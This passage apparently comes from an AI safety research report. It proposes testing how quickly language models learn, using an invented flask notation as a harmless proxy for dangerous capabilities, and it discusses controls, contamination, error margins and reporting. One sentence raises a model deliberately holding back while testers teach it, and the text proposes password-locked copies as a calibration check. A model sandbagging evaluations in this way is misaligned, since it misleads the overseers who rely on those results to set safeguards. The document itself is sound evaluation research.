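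Testers would prefer to measure learning on harmless material, but the results might not carry over to dangerous subjects. For example, OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning of gpt-oss raised its scores considerably in biology but hardly at all in cybersecurity, where the model had not been refusing requests. A general measure of learning speed would not have predicted that difference.

A harmless test could also give a false alarm. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models had normal general abilities but were slow to relearn material about biological threats. They would probably have learned an invented programming language at a normal speed, so a test based on one would not have revealed this slowness. The harmless task should therefore resemble the dangerous one as closely as possible in the skills it needs and in how much the model already knows about it. Testers would still have to show that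 models that learn one quickly also learn the other quickly.

Teaching the dangerous material itself avoids this problem, but it leaves testers with notes or weights that someone could steal, and an attacker might learn from a published learning curve how much effort would be enough. Developers already take some of this risk when they run worst-case fine-tuning tests, and they can reduce it by keeping the results secure and deleting the weights. A test of learning speed could be somewhat safer than a worst-case test because testers can stop early. After an hour, X is clearly learning fast, but its score of 26.7 is still well short of the threshold.

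Stopping early relies on the curve continuing smoothly. Anthropic lists, as a limitation of its own risk assessment, that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale. Testers can also use only the methods they have. OpenAI released GPT-4o about four months before its first o1 model, so outside testers who fine-tuned GPT-4o with the methods available then might have badly underestimated what reinforcement learning could add. Learning speed can help estimate the effect of known methods, but developers would still need to leave a margin for new ones and retest old models when those methods appeared.

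A model might also hold back while testers are teaching it, in which case a slow learning curve would be weak evidence that it was safe.

### Would the warning be right?

A warning has to come early enough to act on, and it can't be wrong too often. Suppose developers measure the learning speed of 100 models that have failed a static test, and that ten of these models will cross the threshold within six months. If the learning test flags eight of the ten, but also a fifth of the other 90, 18 of its 26 alarms will be false. That many false alarms may be acceptable if an alarm only means preparing safeguards sooner, but would be much harder to accept if every alarm meant cancelling a release.

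No published study appears to have measured these error rates for dangerous capabilities, or shown that learning speed is better than static scores at predicting which models will cross a threshold. *EdgeBench* includes a successful forecast of agents' later scores, but only on general tasks and a few hours ahead. Rathi and Radford compared relearning speeds in a harmless subject, using models they had trained for the purpose. The gpt-oss tests covered dangerous subjects, but the researchers did not check whether early progress predicted final scores.

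Developers could begin by testing this on models they have already released. For many of these models, they know the original test scores and what users later did with better tools and training. They could measure how fast the models learn, using only methods available at the time of release, and check whether the fast learners later became more dangerous than developers would have predicted from the original scores.

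## How should a test of learning speed be built and checked?

To find out whether learning scores predict danger, researchers need a test that different laboratories can run in the same way. An invented laboratory notation is a suitable subject because it is harmless but, like many dangerous tasks, requires following an unfamiliar procedure exactly.

### An invented notation

Suppose the notation describes adding coloured water to flasks and taking it out. It has 20 rules, including these:

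- A number before a flask's letter means adding that many millilitres, and a number after it means removing them. So 4K adds 4 ml to flask K, and K3 removes 3 ml.
- The mark ~ doubles the next amount.
- A line that ends in a full stop runs from right to left.

If flask K holds 10 ml, the line "4K ~ K3" leaves 8 ml, because 4 ml go in and then 6 ml come out. With a full stop at the end, the same line leaves 15 ml, because 3 ml come out and then 8 ml go in. A program can calculate every answer, so nobody has to mark the test.

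The test has six stages:

1. A program picks the rules and writes a manual, 64 worked examples and two parallel forms of the test, with 200 items each.
2. The model answers both forms without the manual. It also answers them with each line of notation written out in plain English.
3. The model gets the manual, then 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 64 worked examples, in the same order for every model.
4. After each amount of teaching, a fresh copy of the model answers both forms, so that taking one test can't help with the next.
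5. The model tries items that go beyond the lesson. Some combine rules that the lesson never combined, some ask it to write the notation instead of reading it, and some use a second notation that shares half the rules.
6. The tester checks how much of the lesson lasts.

The plain English items show how well the model could do if the notation were no obstacle. RosettaBench's *Measuring learning, not memorisation* (2026) makes a similar comparison with programming problems. For each problem, it replaces Python's vocabulary with invented words and shows the model six programs in both versions. GPT-5.4 Nano solved 70% of the problems in Python and 0.7% in the invented languages, while Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 95% and 88%. But the invented languages are still Python with different words, so the models had to learn vocabulary more than rules. At least one problem also lent itself to a command that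 the examples never showed, so the notation lesson should cover every rule that the test needs.

The tester should run the whole test both in context and by fine-tuning, using the same text. The tester can choose the fine-tuning learning rate with another notation from the same program, to avoid using up examples from the notation being tested.

The last stage depends on how the model was taught. If it learned in context, the tester can check whether it can still apply the lesson after 20,000 tokens of unrelated work, or whether it can use its own notes in a new session. If it was fine-tuned, the tester can train it on unrelated text and then repeat the test.

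### What the controls are for

A higher score after the lesson may have causes other than learning. Each control deals with one of them:

| Control | What the tester does | Error it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Practice without teaching | Gives the practice items without answers or feedback | Counting familiarity with the task as learning |
| Irrelevant text of equal length | Replaces the lesson with unrelated prose | Mistaking trouble with long inputs for slow learning |
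| Independent restarts of equal cost | Spends the lesson's token budget on fresh attempts without the lesson | Counting extra computing or luck as learning |
| Matched starting scores | Compares models that did equally well beforehand | Counting a head start, or room to improve, as speed |
| A model known not to have the knowledge | Gives it the same lesson | Mistaking recall for learning |

When fine-tuning uses reinforcement learning, rewarding answers at random gives the model practice without teaching it which answers are right. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that random rewards raised one Qwen model's score on a set of mathematics problems by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Correct rewards therefore added only 7.7 points more than random ones.

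Researchers disagree about why random rewards help. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, attribute the gains to contamination. Given the first 60% of each problem, the Qwen model reproduced the rest exactly 54.6% of the time, and on newly generated arithmetic only correct rewards helped reliably. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found that random rewards sometimes produced large gains on newly generated problems too. They think the training brings out abilities the model already has. Under either explanation, a tester without a random-reward control would overestimate how much the feedback taught. With a new notation, practice alone should achieve little, and a large gain would suggest that the rules can be worked out from the items themselves.

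The choice of irrelevant text also matters. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) found that added length lowers scores even when the added text is blank space. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) found that the kind of irrelevant text strongly affects how well a model looks up a fact. With 32,000 tokens of readable, neutral text, a small Qwen model was right at least 96% of the time. Accuracy fell to about half when the same text was hidden from the model but its length was kept. With statements in the same form as the fact, some of which contradicted it, accuracy fell to between 11% and 21% at lengths of 8,000 tokens or more.

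The tester should use ordinary prose as the irrelevant text, because the rules in a manual for another invented notation would compete with the right ones. Adding this text to the plain English items is more informative than adding it to the items given without the lesson, where scores will be near zero anyway and can't fall much. If a model's score on the plain English items drops sharply, the model may be bad at handling long inputs rather than at learning.

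To control for restarts, an untaught copy can answer each item several times and be scored on its most common answer. If the taught model may retry and keep its best answer, the untaught copy should be allowed to do the same. In *EdgeBench*, restarts accounted for most, but not all, of the final score.

Every model starts with a score near zero on new material, so the tester should also match models on the plain English items. To avoid regression to the mean, the tester can use one form of the test to choose the matched models and the other to measure their starting scores.

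A test that needs a model without prior knowledge of the material could use talkie, which Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained on text from before 1931 (*Introducing talkie*, 2026). They also trained a "modern twin" on text from the web, using the same design and computing power. Given a few Python functions as examples, the pre-1931 models could write some correct programs, but only single lines or small changes to the examples.

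No model knows the invented notation, but a modern one knows programming languages with similar rules. If talkie's twin learns the notation much faster than talkie does, that knowledge probably helps. Scanning errors in talkie's training text could also contribute to the gap, since such errors made models learn less efficiently in the researchers' experiments. Talkie also knows about the United Nations, so some later text got through the date filter.

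The test also needs checking. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) compares two samples from the same model, where any difference must be due to chance, and includes cases with a known effect. A learning test could use a copy of the model that has already learned the test's notation but is password-locked to hide it. If the locked copy doesn't improve much faster than an ordinary one, the test can't distinguish recall from learning.

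### Keeping the material new

Once testers publish a notation, developers may train on it, deliberately or not. Choosing recent material gives little protection. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) notes that some current models have training data from as late as June 2026, so only a few months of tasks are new to them. Even specially written tests may contain familiar material. *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) roughly estimates that 277 of the 500 contexts in *CL-bench* are public documents.

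A better solution is to publish the program that writes the notations and use a new secret notation for each round. Testers can publish old rounds so that others can check them. New notations may be harder or easier than old ones, so every round should include the same few open-weight models, whose weights don't change. Testers can use changes in these models' scores to adjust the scores of the other models.

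Running a test can leak its material. During the pilot for *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026), ChatGPT appeared to retain part of an invented rule for weeks. Testers should turn off memory and data sharing, and stop using any notation they have sent to a company's servers.

Developers could also use the published program to generate thousands of practice notations. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) compares a model that has seen three mathematics problems of one kind with a model that has seen 10,000. The next problem may be new to both, but only the first model has to work out how to solve it. Testers should therefore leave some types of rule out of the published program. If a model learns the published types much faster than equally difficult secret ones, it has probably practised on the published types.

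Testers can also look for memorised items by giving each new model the opening of an item and asking it to continue, then comparing the result with its result on similar material from outside the test. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 reproduced 15.1% of a coding benchmark's answers almost word for word after seeing the first 40% of each. The model did the same for 14.5% of other code from the same projects, so the 15.1% is not clear evidence that the benchmark was contaminated. For the notation, testers can compare items from a used form with items they have never sent to anyone.

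### How many items are enough?

Suppose two models each answer 200 independent items before the lesson and 200 after it, and are right about half the time. Each score has a variance of 0.25/200, and comparing two gains involves four scores. The 95% margin of error is therefore

1.96 × √(4 × 0.25 / 200) = 0.139

or about 14 points either way. If one model gains 30 points and the other gains 20, the difference could easily be due to chance. Sixteen times as many items, or 3,200 per test, would reduce the margin to about 3.5 points. If both models start near zero, the pretests add almost no error, and 200 items give a margin of about 10.

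Testers can also reduce the error without writing thousands of items. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends giving both models the same items and analysing the difference on each one, because a hard item then lowers both scores. Averaging over repeated tests removes some of the luck in a model's answers. The table assumes, as in Miller's examples, that the chance of a right answer is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across items and that the two models' chances correlate at 0.5.

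| Design | Margin of error in points |
|---|---|
| 200 different items per test, one run | 13.9 |
| Same items for both models, one run | 12.7 |
| Different items, ten runs | 8.8 |
| Same items for both models, ten runs | 6.7 |
| Same items, ten runs, both forms before and after | 4.7 |

Pairing helps more once repetition has removed much of the luck in the answers. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found this with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. Without pairing or averaging, a difference had to be at least 11 points to count as significant. Either method alone lowered this threshold to 8 points, and both together lowered it to between 2 and 4.

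Miller also gives a formula for the number of items a test needs. In one example, 969 items give an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference. But the example uses 1/9 for the variance of the paired difference when it should use 1/12, and correcting this lowers the number to about 730. Comparing gains takes two tests, so each would need about 1,450 items on the same assumptions.

All these figures assume independent items, but items that a program writes from the same rules are not independent. A model that misunderstands the ~ mark will get most of the items that use it wrong. The usual correction divides the number of items by

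1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of items per group and ρ is the correlation between scores within a group. If the 200 items fall into 20 groups of ten, one for each rule, and ρ is 0.2, they are worth only about 71 independent items. The 14-point margin then becomes 23. Miller found that a similar correction tripled the standard error on one real reading test, which had 9,622 questions about 588 passages. More rules would therefore help more than extra items about the same rules.

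Fine-tuning adds another source of error, because two runs on the same examples can produce different models. If each model's gain varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 4 points, comparing two models on one run each adds a standard error of 5.7 points, however many items the test has. Training each model ten times and averaging the gains would reduce this to 1.8 points, but retesting a single trained copy would not reduce it.

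Testers should also report the average result across runs, not just the best. In one of Mao and colleagues' experiments, a model that started at 13.5% reached 80% in its best run, but the average gain over 16 runs was only 4.5 points.

### Checking what the scores predict

A precise learning score may still be useless if it lacks incremental validity, meaning that it doesn't improve on predictions made from static tests alone. To check, researchers could give many models the notation test and some static tests in January. In July, they could measure how well the same models do on other tasks with better tools, feedback or fine-tuning, and see whether adding the learning scores to the static scores makes the predictions more accurate.

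A few static scores should be enough. *BenchScope* (2026) found that six benchmark scores for 4,576 models contained about as much information as 1.7 independent scores. The July tasks should also look different from the notation test. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) found that benchmarks with the same format sometimes correlate more closely than benchmarks meant to measure the same thing.

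The main obstacle is that there are few models to compare. Suppose learning scores correlate at 0.6 with later results across ten models. The standard way to calculate a confidence interval converts the correlation to a scale on which its standard error is 1/√(n − 3), where n is the number of models:

- On this scale, 0.6 becomes 0.693.
- The standard error is 1/√7, or 0.378, so the 95% interval runs from −0.048 to 1.434.
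- Converted back, the interval runs from about −0.05 to 0.89.

The true relationship could be anywhere from absent to very strong. Controlling for one static score widens the interval further, to between −0.11 and 0.90 if the correlation is still 0.6. One unusual model can also change the correlation substantially, as o3-mini did in *EvaLearn*.

Researchers can get more cases by using checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during its training. Mao and colleagues report that two checkpoints of the OLMo-2 model both scored 3.5% on a set of arithmetic problems, but after the same further training, the best run from one reached 8.5% and the best from the other reached 55%. Researchers could check whether the notation test predicts such differences. However, checkpoints of one model share a design and much of their training, and most of their abilities rise together as training goes on.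 Comparing checkpoints with equal static scores reduces the second problem, but even many checkpoints of one model show only how that model developed.

Different models from one developer are also related. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), which had models rank business ventures, the rankings from versions of GPT-5 correlated at between 0.80 and 0.97. Suppose researchers test 40 models, five from each of eight families. If learning scores correlate at 0.8 within a family, and so do the errors in predicting later results, the 40 models are worth

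40 / (1 + 4 × 0.8 × 0.8) = 11.2

independent ones, hardly more than the ten in the first example.

Desai and colleagues deal with this by resampling whole families when they calculate confidence intervals. Their study has 53 models from 31 families. With 31 independent cases, a correlation of 0.6 would have an interval from 0.31 to 0.79, which excludes zero but is too wide to establish how strong the relationship is. Researchers should also check that a formula fitted to some families predicts results for the others.

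### What to report and when to test further

A learning score depends on what the tester allowed. Mao and colleagues build this into their definition of what a model can reach, which is the best average performance that a stated set of training methods can produce within a stated budget. A report on the notation test for an invented model might include:

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Unit | Worked examples, with the number of tokens also given |
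| Budget | The manual and 64 examples, with ten runs |
| Harness | No tools, no memory between items, highest reasoning setting |
| Start | 2% without the lesson |
| Ceiling | 92% on the plain English items |
| Curve | 20% after the manual, 38% after 4 examples, 55% after 16, 64% after 64 |
| Gain within the budget | 62 points, plus or minus 4 |

The report should also give the results of the controls, the training settings for the fine-tuned version, and the number of runs that failed.

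Before the test, the developer should decide what result would lead to further testing. No validation study has yet shown which gain should cause concern. For now, the developer could set the bar at the highest gain of any model that has already had full tests in the dangerous subject and scored well below the capability threshold. Suppose that gain is 65 points. The invented model's measured gain was 62, but its true gain could be as high as 66, so it should have the full tests.

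The decision to test a model further should depend on the top of the interval for its gain. If a model needed further testing only when its gain was clearly above 65, a developer could avoid it by using so few items that the result was never clear. Using the top means that an imprecise test leads to more testing, which gives developers a reason to measure carefully.

If a model scores above the bar, the developer should follow up with worst-case fine-tuning and long runs with feedback in the dangerous subject itself, under tight security. If it scores below the bar, the developer should still run any tests it had already planned, because a model may learn a harmless notation slowly and still have hidden knowledge of a dangerous subject. The developer should repeat the notation test before offering fine-tuning or releasing the weights, and whenever a much better harness or training method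 appears.
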